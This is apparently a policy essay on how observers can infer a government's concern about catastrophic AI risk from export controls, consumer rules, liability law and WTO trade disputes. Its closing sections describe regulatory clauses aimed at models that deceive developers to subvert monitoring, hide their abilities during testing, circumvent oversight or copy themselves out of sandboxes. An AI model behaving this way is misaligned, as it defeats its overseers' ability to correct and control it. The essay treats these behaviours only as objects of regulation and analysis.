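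*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that state media described the two developers as cleared to take their models abroad. An account linked to the state broadcaster said that AI companies could carry on with commercialisation "as usual". If so, companies lose almost nothing under the draft, and an observer can infer very little from it about risk concern. Limits as broad as those under discussion in July would have been stronger evidence that Chinese leaders feared something, because Alibaba and ByteDance would have given up foreign sales, though the fear might still have been of American spies.

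### American limits on chips and models

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department said it was acting because China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, develop weapons of mass destruction and abuse human rights. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim, saying that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

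China regards the controls as an attempt to hold back its companies and secure an American monopoly. The effect on the race is largely undisputed. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the controls have so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them.

In this case, the American lead in AI is hard to treat as a side benefit. When officials defend a tariff on safety grounds, an observer can at least try to separate its purpose from its by-product. But American officials who fear Chinese military power want the lead itself, because they think it makes the country safer. The same lead makes money for American AI companies, whether or not the officials are sincere.

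The controls hurt some domestic companies, and the coalition behind them divides much as Yandle would predict. Chipmakers lose sales, and Nvidia said in April 2025 that new limits on its H20 chip would cost it about $5.5 billion. AI developers, which buy chips rather than sell them, benefit when Chinese competitors have fewer. Anthropic supports the controls and cites security and safety. It can be entirely sincere and still gain from them, so it fits both of Yandle's roles, the Baptist who supports a rule on principle and the bootlegger who profits from it.

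Later decisions under Trump suggest that the government was willing to relax the controls for money. In August 2025 his administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent going to the US government. Officials also defended the sales on strategic grounds, arguing that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would stay dependent on American technology. But taking a share of the revenue does not stop the Chinese military from using the chips. Like the EU's delays, the decisions indicate that the government of the day valued the restriction no more than what it expected to gain by relaxing it. They do not show that Biden's officials had been insincere three years earlier. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a later article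 that applies Yandle's theory to several American administrations, finds that the kind of moral argument that succeeds varies dramatically between administrations.

Chip controls are little evidence either way about whether Washington fears catastrophic AI, because a government in a technological contest would want to deny its rival chips even if it were unconcerned. A concerned government might want the same, to gain time for safety work without falling behind. The controls also slow the rival's AI, whereas a foreign observer wants to know whether a government would slow its own.

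American export controls on chips also make Chinese behaviour harder to interpret. Zhang argues that the controls intensified the US-China rivalry and so reduced Beijing's incentive to regulate strictly. A Chinese rule that delayed new models would do more harm to companies already short of chips, so even a leadership that feared AI might decide against it. In that case, American observers should infer less from the absence of such a rule, since their own government's controls helped deter Beijing from adopting one.

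A more informative American measure came in June 2026, when the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, The Straits Times reports. An order that takes a leading American company's best products off the market is hard to explain as industrial protection. The administration lifted the limits on Fable after new safeguards were added, which fits a fear of misuse. In July, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. The government said it feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models. A fear of losing control of the models themselves would have given officials no reason to restrict access by nationality.

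## Consumer protection

Consumer protection is the hardest motive to separate from concern about catastrophe because, unlike censorship and industrial protection, it gives a government a kind of safety. An official who writes a rule against chatbots that encourage suicide and one who fears loss of control both want AI to do less damage. They can sincerely give the same reasons, and they need the same policy tools. For example, a company can put thousands of test questions to a model and check the answers for encouragement of self-harm or for help with biological weapons. Requirements to report incidents, let a human take over or pay for damage also suit either purpose.

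Consumer harms and AI catastrophes differ in frequency and scale. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in 100,000 of its users each year. With 100 million users, there would be 1,000 cases a year. Relatives and lawyers will talk about many of them, and regulators can correct a bad rule as new cases come in. If AI had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90 percent chance of a decade without one. A government that acts only on complaints would regulate the chatbot harms but might never address the risk of catastrophe. It therefore matters whether complaints prompted a consumer rule.

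### Couriers and recommendation algorithms

China issued its rule on recommendation algorithms, which created the filing system, on 31 December 2021, and it took effect the following March. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) traces the rule to 2017, when the Party turned against ByteDance's news apps because algorithms were deciding what people read. Officials added the consumer and worker provisions later. Platforms must protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. They must not use algorithms for excessive price discrimination, or design them to addict users or make them overspend. Users can turn recommendations off, delete the tags that platforms use to profile them, and demand an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

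The worker provisions followed a public outcry after academics and journalists documented how delivery algorithms pushed food couriers into dangerous and exploitative work. The ban on price discrimination came during the 2021 crackdown on big technology platforms. Without the outcry or the crackdown, China would probably still have had a rule on recommendation algorithms, since the Party wanted one to control the news, but the rule would have done less for couriers and shoppers.

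### Labels on AI-generated content

In November 2022 China finished its rules on synthetic media. Providers must conspicuously label AI-generated content that might confuse or mislead the public, register users under their real names, and prompt those users to get consent from anyone whose personal information they edit. Sheehan identifies concern about deepfakes as the core motivation, and the popularity of face-swap apps had made that concern public. A more detailed labelling regulation took effect on 1 September 2025, along with the national standard that explains how to make the labels (Singer and Sheehan 2026, *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*).

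Labels on AI-generated content help people recognise a fake video of a relative asking for money, and they help censors control rumours. They do very little to prevent a catastrophe, because instructions for making a pathogen are just as dangerous with a watermark, and nobody could rely on a system outside human control to keep labelling its output. Fear of catastrophe would hardly ever lead a government to require labels, so s is close to zero and the likelihood ratio is close to 1, however common the other motives are.

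### Companion chatbots

The CAC published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI on 27 December 2025. It issued the final measures with four other agencies on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Singer and Sheehan report that the draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, suggest a break after two hours, and get each user's separate consent before training on their conversations. If a user clearly raised self-harm, a human would have had to take over the conversation, and for minors and the elderly the provider would also have had to alert a guardian or emergency contact.

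The final measures apply to services that offer "continuous emotional interactions", according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). They prohibit content that could encourage minors to do unsafe things, provoke extreme emotions in them or teach them harmful habits. Tech Jack Solutions' *China Sets July 15 Deadline for Companion AI Compliance* reports that the agencies narrowed the draft and left out customer-service bots and productivity tools. Even so, many Chinese firms told Sacks in the summer of 2026 that they were anxious about complying, and some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores.

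California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, has much in common with the Chinese draft. It requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are not human, remind minors to take a break every three hours, and refer users at risk of suicide to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report the number of these referrals each year. The two differ mainly in enforcement, as Californians can sue for damages, while in China the CAC supervises companies directly.

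The death of a teenager in Florida influenced both the California bill and the CAC's draft. He killed himself after becoming attached to a character on Character.ai, and his mother sued the company and Google, which later settled. She also spoke in favour of the bill. Singer and Sheehan write that no incident in China had received comparable publicity, but that people in Chinese policy circles often cited the Character.ai case. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 added dependence on human-like AI to version 2.0 of its safety framework, and the CAC's draft followed three months later. The CAC could also build on older measures against addiction, such as limits on how long minors can play video games.

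The draft's scope suggests that its drafters were thinking about customers, since it left out systems that could not make a Chinese teenager dependent. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains that the draft exempted companies' internal systems, as the 2023 measures on generative AI had, and also products for users abroad.

### Liability

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued its *Opinions on Lawfully Trying Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*. The document is guidance to lower courts, in 24 articles, though Sacks calls it a ruling. The court began drafting it in 2025, as lawsuits accumulated over cloned faces, cloned voices and AI "hallucinations" (false statements that a model generates). People's Court Daily, in *Technology Is Not an Exemption Card* (2026), mentions two widely discussed cases. In one,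 a court cleared the provider of a model that had hallucinated, and in the other, a court held the provider liable because its model had invented criminal charges.

Under the guidance, a victim can recover damages only if the developer, provider or user was at fault, unless a statute sets a stricter standard. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed and what the company could have done about them. A provider is liable if it learns that its model is producing defamatory content about someone and fails to stop it. According to China Youth Daily's report on the guidance (2026), shoppers can also claim punitive damages when fraudsters use AI to imitate a celebrity selling goods, and businesses are liable for harm from unreasonable price differences set by algorithms.

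Physical products get stricter treatment than chatbots. The law professor Sun Haoliang (2026), in *Translating the Rules*, explains that self-driving cars and similar products fall under product liability, which depends on whether the product was defective. Chatbots normally stay under the fault standard because they produce information and do not directly injure anyone. Even medical and financial AI stays under that standard, though its providers owe a higher level of care.

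That distinction makes sense for ordinary accidents, but not for catastrophic ones, because a model that helps someone build a weapon also produces only information. The treatment of open-source software likewise suits ordinary accidents better than catastrophic ones. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed by the state broadcaster, says the court exempted open-source developers partly because they give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. A government afraid of catastrophic misuse would see that lack of control as a reason to demand more care before release. Shen also says the main worry during drafting was that new rules might hold back innovation.

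The court quoted Xi Jinping's July call for measures to prevent loss of control when it presented the guidance. The guidance itself covers torts, intellectual property, evidence, crime and court procedure. Officials evidently now use Xi's phrase as a standard introduction to almost any document about AI, so its appearance in one is little evidence of concern.

Liability is poorly suited to preventing catastrophe because it needs a victim who can sue and a defendant who can pay. A company worth $10 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $10 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to avoid the larger disaster. A government that took the larger disaster seriously would want something that works beforehand, such as mandatory testing. The European Union will soon go further than China on liability, but its strict consumer law will have the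 same limit. A revised directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes producers of defective software, including AI, liable without proof of fault.

### Which risks American documents address

Researchers have counted how often AI laws and policies, mostly from the United States, deal with each kind of harm. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026 on 24 risks. The documents come from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws and policies. For each risk, a document got 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned it briefly and 3 if it set out specific measures, typically in a paragraph or more. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

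| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 (23%) | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 (16%) | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 |
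| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 9 (1%) | 1 |

Federal documents include specific measures on weapons and mass harm as often as on privacy, although the weapons and mass harm category also covers ordinary cyberattacks. Measures on loss of control are less common. Six times as many documents have specific measures against fraud as against AI that pursues its own goals.

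These figures measure attention more than law, because the 684 documents include proposals that never passed, and any member of Congress can add to the count by introducing a bill. They also understate consumer protection, because AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being written for it. Those laws, such as general statutes on fraud and product safety, cover many everyday harms. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers chose the model that scored the documents after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which ran the classification, warns that the model tends to find coverage of a risk wherever a document uses governance language.

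In a smaller count that included instruments from outside the United States, Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 governance instruments by hand against 29 risks on a scale from 0 to 3. The average score was 0.64, and economic and social risks got almost no coverage. Since AGORA consists mainly of American documents in English, neither count can show whether Beijing or Washington pays more attention to loss of control.

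### From everyday harms to catastrophe

China enforces its rules on everyday AI products. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) acted against more than 14,000 products in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against AI abuses, according to a July newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. An observer might infer from this strict enforcement against small harms that the government must also be worried about enormous ones.

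Some governments are more cautious than others about technology in general, and those that are cautious about chatbots may well be cautious about superintelligence too. If 70 percent of governments concerned about superintelligence and 50 percent of unconcerned ones regulated everyday harms strictly, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4. An observer who initially put the probability that a government was concerned at 0.30 should then raise it to about 0.38 on seeing strict regulation.

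Regulatory skill can be evidence against concern about AI risk, even though people also cite it as evidence of concern. The know-how that China's regulators have built up rule by rule would make it easier for a worried leadership to act, but unconcerned governments can acquire such skill too. Skill raises s, the chance that concern leads to a binding rule, and a missing rule counts more heavily against concern when s is high. So a strict consumer regulator with no binding rule on loss of control may deserve a lower estimate of concern than a government that regulates hardly anything. Fear of falling behind in a race can still hold back a skilled regulator, which limits the strength of this inference.

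The biggest objection to treating consumer protection rules as evidence of concern about AI risk is that public pressure can also produce them. Nearly any government will respond when parents blame a chatbot for a child's death. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, under an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order and opposed most AI regulation. Suppose an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that a government is concerned, and that after a scandal 90 percent of concerned governments and 85 percent of unconcerned ones adopt a strict rule. Seeing the rule adopted then raises the observer's estimate only to 0.31. Without a scandal, if the figures are 30 and 10 percent, the same rule raises it to 0.56.

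By that standard, China's rules on AI companions are the best evidence of foresight in consumer protection, since the CAC acted on foreign cases and expert warnings before any well-known tragedy in China. A government must be able to do that to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Still, the foreign cases involved identifiable victims and grieving families, and Chinese parents had worried about screen addiction for years.

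TC260's framework of September 2025 offers a closer comparison because it included warnings about both emotional dependence and loss of control. A draft regulation on dependence followed within three months, and binding rules within ten. Fifteen months later, the warning about loss of control has led to guidelines on agents, with unclear penalties, and another edition of the framework. This difference may be partly because regulators know how to write rules about addiction. Hung and colleagues find that American documents, too, tend to give more detail on risks that fit established regulatory categories. But one would also expect this difference from a government that responds mainly to harms its citizens can see.

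Everyday harms may also take attention away from rare ones, since the same few officials and legislators deal with both and only the everyday harms produce complaints. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the rules that officials would have written with more time.

California was strict about everyday AI harms in both 2024 and 2025, but an observer could not have used that record to predict how Governor Newsom would decide on catastrophic ones. In September 2024 he signed a series of AI bills, including several on deepfakes and one on labelling, but vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. He said he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a bill that singled out models by size and cost. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law on catastrophic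 risk, within weeks of the companion-chatbot law.

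## How trade tribunals judge rules with several purposes

Governments accused each other of hiding one purpose behind another long before they regulated AI, most often over trade. For example, a country may ban a product in the name of health, and foreign producers may call the ban disguised protection because it benefits domestic producers. Critics of the EU AI Act make a similar charge today. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel of three experts hears both sides of such complaints and issues a report. A standing Appellate Body reviewed panels' legal reasoning until December 2019, when it no longer had enough members to sit.

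### The legal structure

Under Article III of the WTO's General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government may not use taxes or regulations to favour domestic goods over competing imports. Article XX lists aims that can excuse a breach, including protecting public morals, protecting health and conserving natural resources that can run out. Under the article's opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau, a government loses this excuse if it applies the rule in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably, or that restricts trade in disguise.

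Technical standards for products also come under a separate agreement that has no list of exceptions. *United States – Clove Cigarettes* (WTO, 2012), an Appellate Body report, explains that under this agreement a standard may harm imports only if the harm comes entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. Suppose a country bans lead paint on toys, and only foreign toymakers use it. The ban harms imports, but only because of the lead. If domestic companies also made one kind of lead-painted toy and the country exempted it, the harm to imports would no longer come entirely from the rule against lead.

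### Japan's liquor taxes

Japan taxed shochu, a spirit whose home market Japanese distillers dominated, much less than other spirits. The European Communities, Canada and the United States complained. The panel's report, *Japan – Taxes on Alcoholic Beverages* (WTO, July 1996), compared the rates in yen.

| Drink (alcohol content) | Tax per kilolitre | Tax per kilolitre for each degree of alcohol |
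|---|---|---|
| Shochu B (25%) | 102,100 | 4,084 |
| Shochu A (25%) | 155,700 | 6,228 |
| Liqueurs (40%) | 328,760 | 8,219 |
| Gin, rum and vodka (38%) | 377,230 | 9,927 |
| Whisky and brandy (40%) | 982,300 | 24,558 |

Even after adjusting for alcohol content, Japan taxed whisky at about four times the rate of the more heavily taxed kind of shochu. The rates did not depend on where a drink was made, so Japanese whisky was taxed the same as Scotch. Japan also offered an innocent explanation, that it wanted to tax drinkers fairly by keeping the tax at a roughly constant share of the price, with higher taxes on expensive drinks.

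The panel checked this explanation against the law, which did not mention any such goal and had no mechanism for adjusting the tax when prices changed. Japan had adjusted the rates only once since 1989. Its figures left out cheap domestic spirits and whisky, and used suggested retail prices although shops often sold at a discount. The panel concluded that Japan had thought of the explanation afterwards.

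Japan also denied that shochu competed with whisky. It cited a survey in which few shochu drinkers said they would switch to whisky, but the disputed taxes had already distorted the prices on which they based their answers. A 1989 tax reform provided better evidence. It sharply raised the tax on the cheapest grade of whisky, which was Japanese, and domestic whisky's market share fell from 26.7 percent in 1988 to 19.6 percent in 1990. Shochu and foreign whisky both gained customers, so they were competing for the same drinkers.

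Japan and the United States both urged the panel to ask whether the law had a protective aim as well as a protective effect, but they reached opposite conclusions when they applied this test. The panel rejected the test, reasoning that laws often have several aims and that there is no clear way to decide which should count. A foreign complainant may be unable to obtain the full legislative record, and even a complete record would not show whether a committee report should count for more than a legislator's speech.

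The Appellate Body agreed that complainants did not have to prove intent. In *Japan – Taxes on Alcoholic Beverages* (WTO, October 1996), it wrote that tribunals can usually detect protection from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure of a measure". A large tax gap may be enough by itself, as it was in this case. But it criticised the panel for treating every nontrivial gap as proof of protection.

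A second Japanese measure, an import duty, helped to settle the matter. Japan argued that the low tax rate on shochu was open to foreigners because distillers in South Korea, China and Singapore also made it. The panel replied that Japan charged a 17.9 percent import duty on foreign shochu. The liquor tax protected Japanese shochu from other spirits, and the duty protected it from foreign shochu. The duty therefore ruled out a non-protectionist reading of the tax.

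### Clove and menthol cigarettes

In June 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with any distinctive flavour except tobacco or menthol. The stated aim was to reduce smoking among young people, since flavourings mask the harshness of tobacco and make smoking easier to start. Clove cigarettes had 0.1 percent of the American market and came overwhelmingly from Indonesia, according to *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*, an article from the American Society of International Law. About a quarter of American smokers used menthol cigarettes, most of which were made in the United States.

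Indonesia argued in its complaint that the menthol exemption was a political compromise with the American tobacco industry. The United States answered that a menthol ban would send millions of addicted smokers into withdrawal, which would burden the health system and create a black market.

Indonesia failed to show that banning clove cigarettes restricted trade more than necessary. It won its claim that the law treated clove cigarettes worse than menthol ones, which depended on whether the two were similar enough to compare. The panel had answered this partly by looking at the law's purpose. The WTO Appellate Body preferred to ask whether the products competed for the same customers. If a rule's purpose decided which products to compare, a tribunal could leave out the product that the rule unfairly spared. The Appellate Body added that a tribunal cannot always identify all of a rule's objectives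 or say which of them matter.

It then examined the American reasons for sparing menthol, which were that a ban might cause mass withdrawal or smuggling. Menthol masks harshness just as clove does, so the aim of protecting young people applied equally to both. Menthol smokers are addicted to nicotine, which they could still have got from ordinary cigarettes, so it was unclear why a ban would have either effect. *The Cloves AB Report* (2012), a trade law blog post, concludes that scepticism about distinguishing clove from menthol probably decided the case.

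The United States also argued that the ban would hurt American companies. They had been exploring flavoured cigarettes as recently as 2008, and fewer young smokers would mean fewer adult smokers later, in a market that domestic producers supplied almost entirely. This expected loss of future customers is good evidence that protection was not the only motive, because a government that cared only about its tobacco companies would not want it. The Appellate Body did not need to weigh this evidence, since it accepted that the ban pursued a legitimate health aim. It ruled against the United States because of the exemption.

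A foreign observer would learn more about how strongly Congress felt about youth smoking from the menthol exemption than from the ban. The ban cost American companies very little at the time, while a menthol ban would have affected a quarter of the market. The two governments settled the dispute in 2014, and the United States kept the exemption.

### China's rare earths

Rare earths are seventeen chemically similar elements used in magnets, electronics and many other products. China, which mined most of the world's supply, limited exports of rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum through duties and quotas. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in 2012.

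China did not try to show that its export limits complied with the basic trade rules, according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq, so the dispute was about whether they were justified anyway. A summary on JD Supra reports that China said it was conserving a resource that could run out and was restricting domestic production as well. The complainants thought China wanted to reserve cheap materials for its own factories. According to ASIL's *WTO Law and the Right to Regulate*, the panel's report of March 2014 found that the limits favoured Chinese manufacturers over foreign competitors and did not qualify as conservation.

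Export limits are a poor way to conserve ore. Suppose a country mines 100 tonnes a year and sells 60 at home and 40 abroad. If it cuts exports to 20 tonnes, another 20 become available at home, where prices fall and factories buy more, so mining may hardly decline. If it instead limits mining to 80 tonnes, it saves 20 tonnes no matter who buys the rest. China also limited production, which could have conserved some ore. But once a country has capped mining, an export quota mainly changes who gets the metal.

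The Appellate Body approved the panel's focus on the design and structure of the quotas, according to InforMEA, a United Nations site on environmental law. It also held that the conservation clause contains no separate requirement that domestic and foreign users bear the burden evenly. In *China–Rare Earths*, Bond and Trachtman argue that the chapeau's ban on discrimination should serve as that requirement when a government says it wants to reduce extraction.

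China lost partly for a reason unrelated to its purpose. When it joined the WTO, it made a separate promise to limit export duties, and the panel held that the exceptions in Article XX did not apply to that promise. China would therefore have lost on the duties even if conservation had been its only aim. An observer who knew only the result could wrongly infer a hidden motive.

China abolished the quotas and duties in 2015. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths, this time citing national security.

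### European seal products

In 2009 the European Union banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunting cruel. It made exceptions for hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and for small hunts to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway complained, arguing that the exceptions mainly helped hunters in Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark, and in EU countries such as Sweden.

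The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, according to the WTO's summary, *EC – Seal Products* (2021). Canada and Norway had proposed less restrictive measures, such as admitting products from hunts that met animal welfare standards, but the Appellate Body agreed with the panel that these were not reasonably available to the EU. The ban still failed the chapeau because of its exception for indigenous hunts.

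ASIL's *Sealing the Deal* lists three problems with that exception. The EU had done nothing to make indigenous hunts less cruel, although cruelty was its reason for the ban. The exception's wording was loose enough that hunts which were really commercial could qualify. And the EU could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use the exception.

The last problem would not be visible in the text of the EU's seal ban, which treated all Inuit alike. *Indigenous Interests and the Chapeau of Article XX* explains that the ban harmed Canadian Inuit by removing the channel they used to distribute their seal products. Danish customs helped process products from Greenland. The article suggests that the Appellate Body could have based its ruling on the doubtful line between commercial and indigenous hunts, but it instead faulted the EU for helping the two groups unequally.

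Concern about cruelty cannot explain the indigenous exception, but the exception does not prove that the EU wanted to protect its own industry, because the EU also had the separate and respectable aim of preserving Inuit communities' way of life. After the ruling, it kept the ban, dropped the exception for managing marine resources and required indigenous hunters to take animal welfare into account. That response fits a sincere concern about cruelty better than a wish to favour European hunters, though the trade was small and the EU gave up little.

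### Comparison, alternatives and exceptions

| Dispute | Stated aim | Suspected aim | Most telling evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's liquor taxes | Tax in proportion to price | Sheltering shochu | Size of the tax gap | Japan lost |
| US clove cigarettes | Less smoking among the young | Sparing American menthol producers | Menthol exemption | Aim accepted, US lost |
| China's rare earths | Conservation | Supplying Chinese factories | Limits aimed at foreign buyers | China lost |
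| EU seal products | Public morals | Favouring Greenland and EU hunters | Design of the exceptions | Aim accepted, EU lost |

The tribunals compared how each rule treated home and foreign products as groups. Losses to some foreign or domestic producers did not settle the question. In the cigarette case, the banned products came mainly from Indonesia, and the competing products that remained legal came mainly from the United States. This comparison can show who benefits from a rule without evidence of what the government wanted, but it cannot show why the government adopted the rule, because a sincere health rule may fall mostly on foreign producers if they make the dangerous product.

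Tribunals also ask whether a reasonably available alternative would serve the government's stated aim equally well while restricting trade less. Suppose a ban reduces youth smoking by 10 percent and blocks $100 million of imports. A labelling rule that achieved the same reduction but blocked only $20 million would count against the ban. A labelling rule that reduced youth smoking by only 6 percent would not, because WTO members may choose their own level of protection.

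The test is easy to pass because governments set their own targets, and a government with a high enough target can often show that nothing short of a ban will meet it. The clove and seal bans both passed this test. When a government doesn't use an equally effective alternative that restricts trade less, this suggests a second motive, but officials may only have overlooked the alternative or wanted a rule that was simple to enforce.

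Exceptions decided both of those cases. An exception is revealing because the same government sets it in the same rule, so differing tolerance for risk cannot explain the different treatment. A government that bans flavours because they attract children should ban menthol too, if protecting children is its only aim. The tribunals asked each government to explain its exception and checked whether the explanation fitted the facts, rather than treating an unexplained exception as proof of protectionism.

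All four governments lost, but that does not show that most rules with mixed purposes are disguised protection, because countries tend to bring complaints they expect to win.

### What tribunals can do that a foreign ministry cannot

Much of this evidence came from questions that the governments had to answer. In the cigarette case, the panel asked the United States about the other flavours it had banned. The United States confirmed that those flavours had been sold only briefly and had held a small market share, which undermined its claim that the ban had also hurt American producers. At the hearing on Japan's appeal in September 1996, the governments answered the judges' questions and could then reply to each other's written submissions. A tribunal that hears no good reason for an exception can rule against the government. A foreign ministry can also ask for the reason, but it may get no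 answer, and then it cannot tell whether the reason is embarrassing or ordinary.

Tribunals also have an easier task than finding out what a government believes. They decide whether it has justified the burden it places on foreign producers. The WTO Appellate Body wrote in the Japanese case that it did not matter if legislators had no wish to protect home industry. A government can therefore lose even if it is sincere, or win without being sincere if it has a plausible aim and treats everyone alike. Even when a tribunal accepts an aim, it does not measure how much the government would sacrifice for it, and risk concern depends on that.

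National security is even harder for tribunals to judge. Article XXI of the GATT allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in circumstances such as war or an international emergency. A WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could check whether such circumstances existed, but the United States maintains that each government decides for itself. When China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American controls on chip exports, the United States replied that the WTO could not review questions of national security.

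Finally, trade tribunals look for one hidden motive, protectionism. A rule that restricts political speech may treat domestic and foreign companies equally, leaving a tribunal nothing to object to. An earlier dispute over books, films and music shows how little such a case may reveal about content control. China allowed only certain state-owned companies to import publications, and said it needed them to screen the content to protect public morals. The United States did not dispute that the forbidden material could harm morals in China, so the panel assumed that it could. In 2009 the Appellate Body ruled against the import restrictions, partly because the government could screen the material itself. China could no longer use public morals to justify favouring state companies, but it could keep its censorship. No judge had to decide whether Chinese leaders wanted to protect morals or silence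 their critics.

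## Tests that separate the motives behind an AI rule

A trade tribunal can ask a government why it exempted menthol, but a foreign ministry usually has only the text of a rule and the public record around it. In 1965 the psychologists Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed a theory of how people infer someone's character from their actions, which shows how to learn more from such evidence.

Effects shared by all the options cannot explain why a person chose one of them. Jones and Davis therefore looked at noncommon effects, which only one option would produce. An inference about why the person chose that option is safer when there are fewer of these effects. Choosing an effect that almost everyone wants reveals little about the person.

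Observers can learn more about the motive behind a rule by comparing it with the nearest alternative, such as an earlier draft or the same text without one clause. Suppose a government could make companies test chatbots for fraud and forbidden political content, or could require the same tests plus one for whether a model resists shutdown. The options differ in one effect, so if the government picks the longer list, fear of losing control of AI is the obvious reason. Comparing the longer list with no rule at all would show many differences, including less fraud, less forbidden political content and delays for foreign companies, and any of them could explain the choice.

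Without such a comparison, an observer can easily credit the wrong cause. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The correspondence bias*, give the example of someone who sees a balloon rise on a windy day and concludes that it contains helium. But situational pressures vary in strength. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) review classic experiments in which people inferred attitudes from behaviour constrained by the situation. They argue that these people were often reasoning well, because pressure makes behaviour more likely without making it certain. Similarly, a clause can still be weak evidence of risk concern if other motives would only sometimes have produced it.

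### Clauses that only a worried government needs

A diagnostic provision is a clause that a government would have little reason to write unless it had one particular motive. Such clauses can reveal a government's concern about loss of control, even in a rule that mostly serves other purposes.

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on catastrophic risk, requires a developer to report to the state if one of its most powerful models deceives the developer in order to subvert its controls or monitoring (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The deception must occur outside a test meant to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if nobody was hurt and the model did not mislead a customer or say anything forbidden. A legislator concerned only with consumer protection, content control or industrial protection would have no reason to want this clause.

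The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties for these models, and its safety chapter has several clauses of this kind. It lists loss of control, defined as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, as one of four risks that companies must always assess for their most capable models. Companies must use testing methods that reduce the chance of a model hiding its abilities. The code's definition of "insider threats" covers AI models as well as disgruntled employees and industrial spies, and companies must run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) so that the models cannot copy themselves out.

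China's May 2026 guidelines on AI agents contain less about loss of control than press reports might suggest. The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* mentions "loss of operational control" once, at the end of a list that also includes data poisoning, privacy leaks, algorithm tampering and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, developers should also detect and block improper behaviour. The newsletter Sinocism prints the Chinese wording for this beside its English version: *fei hegui xingwei* (非合规行为), or "non-compliant behaviour". The term covers any breach of the rules, so it could mean an agent ignoring a stop command or posting banned political content.

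The test fails when an observer overlooks a second motive. Most of the EU code's security measures, such as encryption and background checks, would make sense for a government that feared only foreign spies. Even the phrase "(self-)exfiltration" covers both theft by an outsider and escape by the model. The sandbox requirement is harder to explain by fear of spies alone, so an observer has to judge each measure in such a chapter separately.

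### Models that never leave the company

A model that a company uses only internally has no customers to protect and no public audience to censor, and it doesn't compete with other products. A government that regulates such a model gains few of the usual side benefits. The remaining explanations are that the government fears what the model might do, fears that someone might steal it, or wants to know what the company has built.

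SB 53 covers such models explicitly. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". They must also send summaries of their assessments of this risk to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. A state that mainly wanted to learn the companies' secrets would hardly send the summaries to its disaster agency and tell that agency to restrict access to them.

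The EU code only partly covers models that companies use internally. Companies promise to keep developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to run lighter tests throughout development. But the full assessment and the report to the EU's AI Office are due before release, so a company that kept its best model in-house could delay both. This gap is only weak evidence that the EU is indifferent to the risks of internal models, because it passed the AI Act largely under its powers over the internal market, and laws of that kind usually start from products that companies sell.

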